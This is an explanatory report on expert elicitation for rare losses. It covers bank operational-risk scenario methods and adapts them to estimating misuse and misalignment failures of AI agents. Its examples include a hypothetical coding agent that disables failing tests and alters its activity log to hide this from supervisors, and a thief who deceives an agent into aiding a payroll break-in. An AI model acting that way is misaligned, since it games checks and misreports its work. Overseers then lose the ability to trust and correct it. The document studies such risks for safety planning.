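# Structured expert elicitation for rare failures of AI agents

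## What banks and AI developers are trying to estimate

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. It is useful when a decision depends on an event that has happened too rarely, if at all, for past cases to give its probability. For example, a bank has to decide how much money to hold against a fraud larger than any it has suffered, and a company that releases an AI agent has to decide which safeguards to build against harm the agent has not yet done. Both can ask people who understand the system, but the value of the answers depends a good deal on how they ask.

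Banks have done this under supervision since the 2000s, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Operational risk

The Basel Committee, the body of banking supervisors that writes international capital standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition, in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), includes fines and legal settlements but excludes strategic mistakes and damage to reputation. The Committee sorts the losses into seven types, including internal fraud, external fraud, system failures and errors in processing transactions.

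The usual example is a rogue trader, who takes positions far above the permitted limit and hides them with false entries. The Basel Committee classifies this as unauthorised activity, a type of internal fraud. To quantify the risk, a bank estimates its frequency and severity. Frequency is the expected number of events in a stated period or per stated amount of use, and severity is the size of the loss when an event happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's experts expect such a loss once in twenty years, a frequency of 0.05 a year. They think that half of such losses would be below €50 million and 95% below €800 million. These two amounts are quantiles, values below which a stated share of outcomes is expected to fall. The chance of a rogue-trading loss above €800 million in a given year is then about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 years.

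Operational losses also tend to be heavy-tailed, which means the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows, and a few enormous losses can outweigh all the others combined. A bank with such losses therefore learns little about its worst year from its ordinary ones. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a value more than three standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 740 draws, and doubling that threshold to six reduces the frequency to about once in a billion. In a simple heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of a loss may only halve its probability.

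### What Basel II asked of experts

Basel II, the capital accord that the Basel Committee completed in the mid-2000s, included an option called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). It let banks use their own models to set the capital they held against operational risk. Capital is the owners' funds, which absorb losses before anyone else has to. Under the rules in the Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, the requirement equalled the figure that the bank's internal system produced, provided that its supervisor had approved the system. The Committee prescribed no statistical method, but it set a standard of soundness comparable to a one-year period and the 99.9th percentile. The bank had to estimate its loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible total losses over a year, and find the amount that losses would exceed in only one year out of a thousand.

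Considering only the rogue trader, and ignoring the small chance of two in one year, that amount is the 98% quantile of severity, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The bank had to estimate the loss that only one rogue trader in fifty would exceed, even though it might never have had a rogue trader.

A bank's own records could not supply this estimate. The AMA required at least five years of internal loss data, and a one-in-a-thousand year has about a 0.5% chance of occurring in five. Pooling data across banks would help only to a limited extent. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) draws on survey responses from 42 institutions that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. Five years of data from each would total 210 bank-years, drawn from firms of different sizes in different businesses.

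The Basel Committee required banks to use four inputs: internal losses, losses at other firms, scenario analysis, and factors describing the bank's business environment and controls. Scenario analysis means asking experts how likely plausible severe losses are and how much they would cost. The Committee expected banks to give it more weight where losses were heavy-tailed and observations were few. Banks were also to use it to examine the effect of several large losses occurring at once, and they were to compare the experts' assessments with actual losses over time.

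The experts were business managers and risk specialists, who usually met in workshops. The four US banking agencies of the time (the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS) acknowledged in *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011) that such exercises typically involve some bias and subjectivity. They doubted that a bank could credibly combine losses imagined in a workshop with recorded losses, and told banks to expect close scrutiny if they tried. As one alternative, they suggested that banks run the scenarios through a separate model and use the result to check the main one.

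### Why supervisors withdrew the AMA

Nearly all the banks in the 2009 survey modelled frequency and severity separately, but they differed widely in the severity curves they chose and in how they combined the four ingredients. Banks used scenarios widely, but the Basel Committee found no consistent controls against bias in them. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the Committee proposed to abolish the AMA, saying that the method's complexity and the range of internal models had made capital figures hard to compare and had eroded confidence in them.

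Those complaints are about comparability and leave open whether the experts' estimates were too high or too low. A decade of experience could hardly have settled that for losses expected once in a thousand years. Incentives may also have affected the estimates, since a lower estimate let a bank hold less capital, and the US agencies had listed motivational bias among the faults of scenario workshops. An AI developer has a similar incentive when it estimates the danger of its own product.

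The replacement uses a formula instead of the bank's model and doesn't use experts' scenarios. It takes the business indicator, a figure computed from the bank's income statement and balance sheet, and applies a rate of 12% to the first €1 billion, 15% to the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% to anything above. In the Basel Committee's example, an indicator of €35 billion gives €5.37 billion. A multiplier based on ten years of the bank's losses can then raise or lower the result, but national supervisors may fix it at one, which leaves past losses out of the calculation.

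The EU has applied the new approach since 1 January 2025, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an industry association for operational risk. The UK will follow on 1 January 2027, when the new approach will fully replace the existing ones, as ORX notes in *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, published the final rules in January 2026 in *Implementation of Basel 3.1*. Both jurisdictions leave loss history out of the formula.

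The United States has yet to drop the AMA. The OCC explains in *Regulatory Capital* (2026) that the largest banks must calculate capital under two frameworks and meet the stricter result. One of these frameworks, the advanced approaches, includes the AMA. In March 2026 the agencies proposed removing the advanced approaches and basing operational risk capital on business volume, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the central bank should finalise the rules before the end of the year, Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026).

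### Where banks still use scenarios

The formula sets only the minimum requirement, which bankers call Pillar 1. Under Pillar 2, a bank must also judge whether its capital is adequate for its risks, and its supervisor reviews that judgement. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* extends this internal assessment to all material risks, including operational risk, and calls for a process to estimate even those that cannot be measured precisely. It also calls for forward-looking stress tests and periodic review of whether the scenarios are reasonable and valid.

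*Pillar 2A review* (2026) explains that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority uses this second layer to set additional capital for risks that Pillar 1 misses or captures insufficiently. *The PRA's methodologies for setting Pillar 2 capital* (2026), which takes effect with the new formula, has a separate section on operational risk. When the Authority decided to leave past losses out of the formula, it argued that rare, costly events differ so much from one another that one is generally a poor predictor of the next. If so, someone has to reason about future events directly. ORX reports that the Authority considered the more flexible Pillar 2 methods a better fit for banks with large past losses.

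The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS also valued scenario workshops for preparing managers to spot and reduce exposures. For instance, if a workshop reveals that one employee can both book and confirm a trade, the bank can fix that without agreeing on the probability of a loss.

### The same problem with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. It might read a mailbox, run code, move files or place orders. It counts as deployed once it does real work for users, outside its developer's tests.

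Two kinds of rare failure matter here, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, a thief might get a coding agent to help him break into a hospital's payroll by telling it that he is testing his own firm's security. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developer and user did not intend. An agent told to clear a backlog of failing software tests might disable the tests and then edit the activity log so that its supervisors will not notice, though nobody asked it to do either. An ordinary error, such as misreading an invoice and paying it twice, is neither misuse nor misalignment.

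Experts have to estimate different things for misuse and misalignment. The risk of misuse depends largely on how many people try, how skilled they are and how much uplift the AI provides, meaning the increase in an attacker's chances, number of attempts or damage that is due to AI. With misalignment, there may be no attacker, and the estimate depends on how the system behaves across situations that its testers did not foresee.

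For AI agents, failure frequency is often easier to work with per task than per year. If a serious failure occurs once in ten million tasks, testers who run 100,000 trial tasks have about a 99% chance of seeing none. At fifty million tasks a day, users would encounter five failures daily on average.

Some banking practices are hard to apply to AI agents. A bank measures severity in money lost from its own accounts, while much of the harm from an AI agent may fall on third parties and have no agreed price. Incident records also go out of date faster. The Basel Committee considered loss data most relevant when it had a clear link to a bank's current activities, technology and procedures, and by that test an agent's incident record becomes much less relevant when the developer replaces the underlying model. Banks had to consider simultaneous losses within a single firm, but common-cause failures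 of AI agents, which share one origin and so tend to happen together, can affect many firms. Thousands of companies may run copies of the same model, and one flaw can appear at all of them in the same week.

Several parties need these estimates for different decisions. A developer has to decide whether to release an agent, and with which safeguards and how much monitoring. To choose between two safeguards, it may be enough to know that one cuts the risk ten times as much as the other, without knowing the absolute level of risk. A deployer, the business that uses the agent, decides which permissions to grant and which actions a person must approve. Insurers need an expected annual loss to set a premium and some idea of how many policyholders might claim at once, so ratios are not enough for them. Regulators have to compare figures from rival companies to decide which systems need stricter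 rules, and they face the same difficulty that ended the AMA.

### What makes an estimate better

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated expert gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten happens, and true values exceed the expert's 95% quantiles about 5% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for an event expected once in a thousand years. The evidence has to come from other questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and it helps only if skill on those questions carries over to the rare event.

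An expert can be well calibrated just by being vague. A range from one incident a decade to ten thousand a year will probably contain the true rate, but it doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard. A better estimate is also informative, meaning that its range is narrow enough to affect the decision. A narrow range has no value in itself, though, because overconfident experts give narrow ranges too.

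Whether different panels reach similar estimates is a separate question. Suppose two panels study the same scenario with the same evidence, and one estimates a probability of 1 in 100 while the other estimates 1 in 100,000. A decision based on either estimate would depend mostly on who was on the panel. Agreement between panels is weaker evidence of reliability than disagreement is of unreliability, because two panels can share a blind spot or have read the same alarming report.

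The last criterion is that other people can audit the reasons for an estimate. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS wanted scenario analysis to be clearly defined, repeatable and transparent, with written reasoning behind each estimate and an independent challenge to it. Written reasons do not guarantee that an estimate is right, but they let a reviewer see which assumption the result depends on. This matters a great deal for AI agents. When a developer gives an agent access to a payment system, the reviewer can find the steps in last quarter's estimate that assumed the agent had no such access and ask the experts about those steps again.

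## Defining a scenario and dividing it into parts

A bank can hold only a limited number of workshops, so it has to choose which losses its experts will assess. The choice matters because a few events account for most of the money lost. *Structured Scenarios* (Yao, Condamin and Naim, 2018) cites ORX data in which fewer than 0.5% of loss events produced more than 75% of total losses over six years.

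### Choosing the scenarios

ORX's *2024 Scenario Process Maturity Matrix* (2024) is a grid on which a bank rates its own scenario process as foundational, developing or advanced. ORX developed it for the *2024 Scenario Process Benchmark and Research Study*, which 75 banks and 14 insurers took part in. A bank at the foundational level mostly reacts to events, or considers only the risks that its regulator points out. A bank at the advanced level searches for risks on a regular schedule and covers all material risks, emerging risks and risks that business managers consider a priority.

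The advanced bank takes candidates from its list of top risks, from its taxonomy (a classification such as the Basel Committee's seven loss types) and from self-assessments in which business units rate their own risks and controls. A committee then compares the scenarios with the bank's inventory of material risks. If the inventory includes the collapse of a payments supplier and no scenario does, the committee has found a gap. This comparison cannot reveal a risk that is missing from both the scenarios and the inventory. Because the matrix rates how orderly the process is, a bank could also earn the top rating in every row and still miss its worst loss.

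Scenarios go out of date too. ORX expects an advanced bank to review its scenarios periodically, to re-examine a scenario when certain measured changes (triggers) occur, and to retire obsolete ones. For an AI agent, sensible triggers might be a new underlying model, permission to make payments or a tenfold rise in use.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, had to build its own list of scenarios for cyber attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. SaferAI combined types of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with types of target and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. It removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favoured attacks with historical precedents. It also looked for attacks that AI might make easier, more frequent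 or possible for the first time. This process produced nine scenarios. Adding up their risks gives the total risk only if each scenario also represents similar attacks, because any attack that isn't represented counts as zero.

### Writing an answerable question

A chosen scenario still has to be turned into a question that experts can answer. Yao and colleagues point out that experts discussing a cyber attack may be assessing the average attack, an extreme but plausible one, or the whole range. An answerable question states the event, the loss threshold, the period and the population, meaning the set of systems or tasks in which the event could occur.

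Take the coding agent that edits its activity log so that its supervisors will not notice what it did. A vague version of the scenario would be: "How likely is it that our agent covers its tracks and causes serious harm?" One expert may think of a deleted line in a log and another of a ruined company. A better version is:

> How many incidents will occur during 2027 in which our coding agent, while working for a paying business customer, deletes or alters a record of its own actions without the customer's instruction, and the resulting costs to customers exceed $1 million within 90 days of discovery?

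The population is all the tasks that paying business customers give the agent. If the company expects two billion of these tasks in 2027, an answer of four incidents means one per 500 million tasks. The question also needs a closing date, say the end of 2028, because some incidents will be discovered late. Incidents that nobody discovers won't be counted, so for this kind of behaviour the answer covers only some of the incidents.

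The company can test whether two judges would agree by giving them invented cases and comparing their rulings before any expert sees the question.

| Case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer tells the agent to delete logs older than 30 days, and it does | No | The instruction covers the deletion |
| A power cut leaves the log incomplete | No | The agent did not alter the record |
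| The agent edits a log, and the customer spends $40,000 checking its systems | No | The costs are below the threshold |
| After a faulty update, the agent alters logs at 300 customers, which lose $10,000 each | Yes, once | One shared cause makes one incident, and the costs add up to $3 million |

The company has to write down the rule behind the last ruling, because another judge could reasonably count 300 separate incidents, each below the threshold. Banks face this problem with mis-selling, where one bad sales policy can lead to millions of small claims.

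With this wording, the judges can agree that the agent altered the log without deciding what it was trying to achieve. They can then classify the cause separately as misalignment, misuse by an intruder or ordinary error. People will probably disagree more about the cause than about the event.

### Exposure, occurrence and impact

In a typical bank workshop, the experts receive a storyline, some losses from other firms and a few figures about the business, and they estimate the scenario's frequency and severity. Yao and colleagues object that these estimates are only loosely connected to the assumptions behind them. Their alternative, the XOI method, divides every scenario into exposure, occurrence and impact. The experts assess each part, and a computer calculates the resulting losses.

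Exposure is the number of units that the event could strike, such as traders, buildings or computer systems. Occurrence is the event striking one of them, and the experts estimate its probability over the next year. Impact is the resulting loss. In the rogue-trading scenario, the units are traders, the occurrence is a trader going rogue, and the impact is the size of the hidden position multiplied by the market's movement.

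Each part has drivers, the quantities that determine it. Yao and colleagues work through a cyber attack that disables a bank's five critical applications: cards, transfers, trading, loans and internet banking. The number of applications and the revenue that depends on each come from business records. Experts draw on outside research and past losses to estimate a 5% to 20% probability of an attack per application. They expect 80% of attacks to be long and partial, cutting revenue by 20% for 2 to 12 days, and the rest to be short and total, stopping all revenue for up to two days. The card application brings in $10 million to $20 million. If that is a daily figure, a long attack on it at the midpoints of these ranges costs $15 million × 20% × 7 days = $21 million in lost revenue, before any compensation to clients.

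The program then simulates the coming year a million times. In each run, it draws at random whether an attack occurs on each application. If one does, it draws the type of attack, the recovery time and the other drivers, works out the cost and adds it to the year's loss. The 99.9% quantile is the loss that only 1,000 of the million runs exceed. To test a safeguard, the bank can halve the recovery time for long attacks and run the simulation again.

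Dividing the scenario also makes some assumptions easier to check. If attacks on the five applications are independent, an annual probability of 5% per application gives a 23% chance of at least one attack in a year, and 20% per application gives 67%. A bank that has gone ten years without such an attack has reason to doubt this range, since even at 5% per application the chance of ten years without one is only about 8%.

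### The pilot with eight US banks

*A pilot project for peer benchmarking of operational risk scenarios* (Condamin, Marie and Naim, 2018) describes a six-month trial of XOI that the American Bankers Association, a trade body, organised with eight US banks in 2017 and 2018. The trial covered six scenarios: a cyber attack on a critical application, mis-selling to retail customers, rogue trading, theft of customer data, breach of antitrust rules and lawsuits by employees. The group chose the scenarios and agreed on a common structure and list of drivers for each. Each bank then entered its own figures on a standard form, and the organisers ran the simulations, scaled the results and compared them.

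For some scenarios, the severity at the 1-in-1,000 level still varied by a factor of ten between banks after Yao and colleagues expressed it in days of revenue. They attribute part of the spread to differences between the businesses and the rest mainly to how the experts perceived their own controls. A reviewer can at least find out which driver two banks disagree about, which would be difficult if each had supplied only a total.

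Yao and colleagues also found that precise definitions made it easier to collect opinions, and participants considered the comparison with their peers the main benefit. However, the method's developers were reporting on their own trial and had no comparison group of banks making direct estimates. Because all eight banks used the same structure, comparing them with one another could not reveal a cause of loss that the structure lacked.

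The approach spread after the pilot. According to *Risk.net*'s *Industry initiative of the year* (2020), the association started a project in 2019 to standardise cyber scenarios for banks in the US stress-testing programme, partly because differences in practice had led to accusations of gamesmanship. ORX (2021) ran its own project on structured scenarios with Elseware, the software firm that developed the banks' tool.

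### SaferAI's four factors

For cyber misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million = $60 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $180 million. SaferAI estimates the factors without AI and then with it, and the difference is the uplift.

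XOI starts from what a bank has to lose, while SaferAI starts from the people who might attack. SaferAI's division suits misuse because it allows separate estimates of the different effects AI may have, such as drawing in people who previously lacked the skill to attack or letting existing groups attack more often. A misalignment scenario needs to be divided differently.

Murray and colleagues divide the probability of success further, into a probability for each step that an attack requires. They stop dividing when an expert can estimate each step. They leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not required, because the probabilities are multiplied together, and an unnecessary step with a probability of 50% would halve the estimate.

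Experts also have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. If each of four steps has a 10% chance, the chance that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who has managed the first step is probably skilled, and might have a 50% chance at each of the others. The overall chance is then 1 in 80, which is 125 times as high.

### Partition dependence

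The list of categories that experts see can change their answers. In partition dependence, estimates drift towards equal shares among the categories listed. A person with no information about ten candidates might reasonably give each a 10% chance. People who do have information also seem to start near equal shares and then adjust too little.

Clemen and Ulu described this with a simple model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. The stated probability is a weighted average of the expert's real belief and an equal share. Suppose an expert believes that log tampering accounts for 5% of serious agent incidents, and that equal shares have a weight of 0.2:

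- With two categories, "log tampering" and "anything else", the expert states 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.
- With ten categories, the expert states 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.
- If the analyst splits log tampering into "deleting" and "altering", making eleven categories, the two answers add up to about 7.6%.

The expert's belief is the same throughout. For a rare failure, an equal share of the probability is almost always far too high, so the bias pushes the estimate up. But the model can't be right with a constant weight at very low probabilities, because it would turn a belief of one in a million into an estimate of one in ten when the choice is between yes and no.

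In a 2003 experiment with only 73 participants, Fox and Rottenstreich asked people to read part of a recommendation letter and estimate the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the applicants. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated this and three other experiments from the series with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of them, including the one about the job, but could not consistently reproduce the one in which people chose between bets.

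Fox and Clemen showed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis. It affected estimates for ranges of numbers as well as for separate events. An analyst who offers loss bands of "under $1 million", "$1 million to $10 million" and "over $10 million" is therefore likely to get a higher estimate for the top band than one who splits the smaller losses into more bands.

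One remedy is to ask different experts the same question with different categories and compare how much their answers differ. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, developed a statistical correction for experts who answer online or in a workbook. It estimates how strongly answers are pulled toward equal probabilities for every category and toward the expert's previous answers, and is meant to recover the underlying belief.

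### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their full tree for a car that would not start had six named causes, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the named causes removed. Each student divided 100 starting failures among the branches shown.

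Students who saw a shorter fault tree for a car that won't start should have attributed the missing causes' share of failures to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that in one group the share for "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose only to roughly 16%, and the students attributed most of the difference to the causes still listed. Mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw the shorter trees also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

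The researchers compared the groups with each other and not with garage records, so the experiment shows that the estimates were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. A tendency to give every branch an equal share cannot explain the whole effect, because with four branches it would pull "other" towards 25%, and the estimate stayed well below that. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested other explanations and identified availability, the tendency to judge causes as more likely when they come to mind easily, as a broad threat to such estimates. Unclear categories added to the problem.

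For AI agents, the mechanics' result is worrying because the mechanics knew cars far better than anyone knows how a new agent will fail. Adding a line marked "other" to the form is unlikely to be enough. The analyst could ask each expert to write down possible routes to the failure before seeing the tree, then add any missing routes to it.

### Divided or direct estimates

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that finer division has drawbacks. An expert who judges the overall chance that a state will break into a network can draw on past outcomes, including those reached by routes that no diagram lists. Once the analyst divides the task, the estimate leaves out some of those routes. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent attack. Murray and colleagues prefer to leave a step whole when there are data on its outcome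 but not on how it comes about.

SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts for the probability that a given attacker would complete a given step with the help of an AI model able to solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty. In a public exchange with SaferAI, a critic argued that it would be better to show the experts everything the model can do and ask them directly for the annual damage. Experts might then account for effects that multiplying separate estimates ignores. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences.

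To illustrate the first effect, suppose that 100 attackers with a 1% success rate and 300 attackers with a 3% success rate are equally likely, and that each attacker attacks once. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (2%) gives four expected successes. The correct figure is five, because the first case averages one success and the second averages nine.

SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and that their answers were easier to combine. It also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which dividing a question into parts improved probability estimates, though it granted that these were old and might not apply to its models. Its main argument was that a direct estimate of the total does not show where the risk comes from, so it gives little help in choosing a safeguard. The critic did not see easier agreement as an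 advantage, arguing that if experts agree on every narrow figure but still disagree about the total, they must disagree with the organiser's model, and the method hides this disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might instead be picturing different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent.

There is a little evidence that reviewers can catch errors in the estimates for individual parts. Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert disputed all three. This test involved only one expert and three errors, and it did not show whether multiplying twelve good estimates gives a good total. A proper test would randomly assign experts to estimate either the whole probability or its parts, for outcomes that the analyst can later observe. SaferAI had not done this,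 and said it was unsure whether multiplying the answers lost the accuracy gained by asking narrower questions.

A developer choosing between safeguards needs an estimate for each part of the scenario, while an insurer needs a total and has good reason to want a direct estimate as well. SaferAI hopes to collect both and use the direct estimates to find where its division of the scenario is unrealistic, but it has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts. Experts should answer the direct question first, before they see a tree that may be missing branches. If they expect ten incidents a year but multiplying the parts gives one in ten years, they can search the tree for a missing route or for two steps that tend to succeed together.

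## Asking for frequency and severity, and fitting a loss distribution

Suppose an expert at a bank believes that rogue traders will cause a loss once every ten years on average, that half of these losses will exceed €20 million, and that 5% will exceed €200 million. (The figures are invented.) An analyst can ask about these beliefs in several ways. Some questions are easier to answer than others, and some produce answers with much less information about the largest losses.

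### Question formats

In 2008 the Basel Committee collected scenario estimates from banks in three formats, and each bank used the one closest to its own practice. The committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) reports that 34 banks used the individual format, 18 used the percentile format and 13 used the interval format.

In the individual format, the expert gives one severity and one probability for each scenario, such as "€200 million, once in 200 years". This is quick and requires little knowledge of statistics. But the answer could mean a loss of about €200 million or of at least €200 million, and it doesn't show whether a worse case would cost €250 million or €2 billion.

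In the interval format, the expert gives a frequency for each of several ranges of loss. The expert above would expect a loss below €20 million once in 20 years, one between €20 million and €200 million about once in 22 years, and one above €200 million once in 200 years. These answers show how the losses are distributed, but they are open to partition dependence because the analyst chooses the ranges. A top range with no upper limit is also a problem. The highest range that any bank submitted ran from €634 million to infinity.

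In the percentile format, the expert says how often the event occurs and then gives the severity at stated percentiles. In this example, the event occurs once in ten years, with a median loss of €20 million and a 95th percentile of €200 million. An analyst can fit a curve directly to these answers. But many managers don't think in percentiles, and seven of the 18 banks asked for percentiles as high as the 99.9th. For an event that happens once in ten years, a loss above the 99.9th percentile occurs only once in 10,000 years.

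*Sensitivity analysis of scenario models for operational risk Advanced Measurement Approach* (Chaudhary, 2014) gives two plainer wordings. With one, the analyst asks for the largest of the next 100 losses and treats the answer as the 99% quantile. This is slightly inaccurate because the largest of 100 losses exceeds the 99% quantile about 63% of the time. Asking what amount one in 100 such losses will exceed would be more exact.

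The other wording asks for the largest loss over a number of years, such as 25. The percentile of that loss depends on how often the event happens. If it happens once a year, only one loss in 25 is as bad as the 1-in-25-year loss, so that loss is the 96th percentile. If it happens once in five years, the bank expects only five losses in 25 years, so the 1-in-25-year loss is the 80th percentile. As Chaudhary points out, experts may think they are describing an extreme loss when they are describing a fairly ordinary one.

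A fourth format asks how often a loss will exceed a given amount, or what amount a loss will exceed only once in N years. The expert above would say that losses exceed €20 million once in 20 years and €200 million once in 200 years. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) cites a handful of studies suggesting that bank experts understand the "how often" version well. That is a good reason to prefer this format, though experts who understand the question may still answer it inaccurately.

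Its weakness is that long periods can mislead experts. They may take "once in 100 years" to mean that nothing will happen for decades, yet at a constant rate such a loss has almost a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years. They may also start imagining how banking will look in a century. The analyst should explain that the question is about next year's risk, and that "once in 100 years" means a 1% chance in that year.

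Whichever format the analyst uses, the frequency and the severity must describe the same events. If one expert counts every unauthorised trade that loses more than €10,000, and another gives the median loss for trades that lose more than €1 million, combining their answers will greatly overstate the risk. The Basel Committee suspected that some of the variation it found came from banks using different minimum loss amounts.

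### What the banks estimated in 2008

Sixty-five banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. Some sent only their largest, but they also reported how many they used in total. The median bank used 115, and the middle half used between 41 and 600. The median was 673 in Japan and 71 in North America, which suggests banks had very different ideas of what counts as a separate scenario.

The estimates varied just as much. A typical bank's largest scenario was about €65 million, but the middle half of banks ranged from €25 million to €318 million. Estimates for unauthorised trading ran from €1 million to €1.2 billion. Much of this variation reflects the banks' different sizes and businesses.

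To compare the banks, the Basel Committee combined each bank's scenarios and calculated how often they implied losses above a given amount. The median bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. These amounts are for single losses, not a year's total.

The Basel Committee warned that these amounts partly reflect a bank's size, because a large bank has more losses of every kind. The individual format probably also lowered the 1-in-1,000-year figure. The Committee used those answers without adjusting them, so for about half of the banks its calculation included no loss larger than the largest the bank had named.

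Counting each scenario once, regardless of frequency, would have been misleading. In the Committee's example, a bank has one scenario of a €1 million loss every year and another of a €100 million loss once a century. About 100 of every 101 losses will be €1 million, so the median loss is €1 million. Counting each scenario once would instead give €50.5 million, the midpoint of the two amounts.

### From answers to a loss distribution

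Experts usually give only two or three points on the loss distribution, and the analyst fits a curve to fill in the rest. Recorded losses can't replace the curve at the extreme end. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that, for one typical heavy-tailed distribution, a bank would need about 141,000 recorded losses to estimate the 99.9% quantile to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error would be larger than the quantile.

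In the usual model, the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. At a rate of 0.1 a year, it gives a 90.5% chance of no loss in a year, a 9% chance of one and a 0.5% chance of two or more.

The most common choice for the size of a loss is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal curve. It has two parameters, the median and a measure of spread, sigma (σ), so two quantiles determine it. When a bank supplied more than two, the Basel Committee chose the distribution whose quantiles came closest to the expert's answers.

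The 95% quantile of a standard normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. For the rogue-trading example, this gives:

σ = ln(200 ÷ 20) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

With one event every ten years, a loss that occurs once in 100 years is the worst one in ten. The analyst therefore needs the 90% quantile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle:

€20 million × e^(1.40 × 1.28) ≈ €120 million

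A loss that occurs once in 1,000 years is the worst one in 100. The 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the middle:

€20 million × e^(1.40 × 2.33) ≈ €520 million

A simulation of many years, like the one in XOI, then combines the two distributions into yearly totals. The total that the bank exceeds in one year out of 1,000 is slightly above €520 million, because a few years contain more than one loss.

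### Why the largest losses move most

Small changes in the expert's answers can greatly change the result. The table shows the effect of changing one answer at a time. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Estimate | Events | Median | 95% quantile | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in 10 years | 20 | 200 | 120 | 520 |
| Higher 95% quantile | 1 in 10 years | 20 | 300 | 165 | 920 |
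| Lower median | 1 in 10 years | 10 | 200 | 103 | 690 |
| Higher frequency | 1 in 5 years | 20 | 200 | 200 | 740 |

Raising the expert's 95% quantile by half while keeping the median fixed increases the 1-in-100-year loss by 37% and the 1-in-1,000-year loss by 77%. These losses are the 90% and 99% quantiles of the lognormal model, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale through the expert's median and 95% quantile. A quantile moves more the farther it is from the median, and the 99% quantile is 1.4 times as far away as the 95% quantile, while the 90% quantile is closer.

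The same geometry explains why lowering the median raises the 1-in-1,000-year loss by a third, even though the expert is now more optimistic about ordinary losses and hasn't changed the estimate for bad ones. Lowering the line at the median while holding it fixed at the 95% quantile makes it steeper, so it rises beyond that quantile. In Chaudhary's example, a bank with ten losses a year improves its controls and reduces its median loss from 5 million to 4 million, and the capital it needs rises by 32%. An expert is unlikely to expect this, and a bank that understands it could reduce its required capital by overstating its ordinary losses.

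An analyst can guard against both problems by showing experts what their answers imply. An expert who finds €690 million absurd can then revise the quantiles. However, experts who see the capital figure may adjust their answers until they like the result, so it is better to show them only the implied losses.

### One curve for every risk

The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of guidelines for banks that used the AMA, observed that many banks chose a distribution in advance and used the experts' answers only to set its parameters. They often used the same distribution, usually the lognormal, for every category of risk. The Committee objected that this assumes risks differ only in their parameters, and it wanted banks to choose from several distributions according to the type of risk. It also noted that the choice of severity distribution affects the result more than the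 choice of frequency distribution does.

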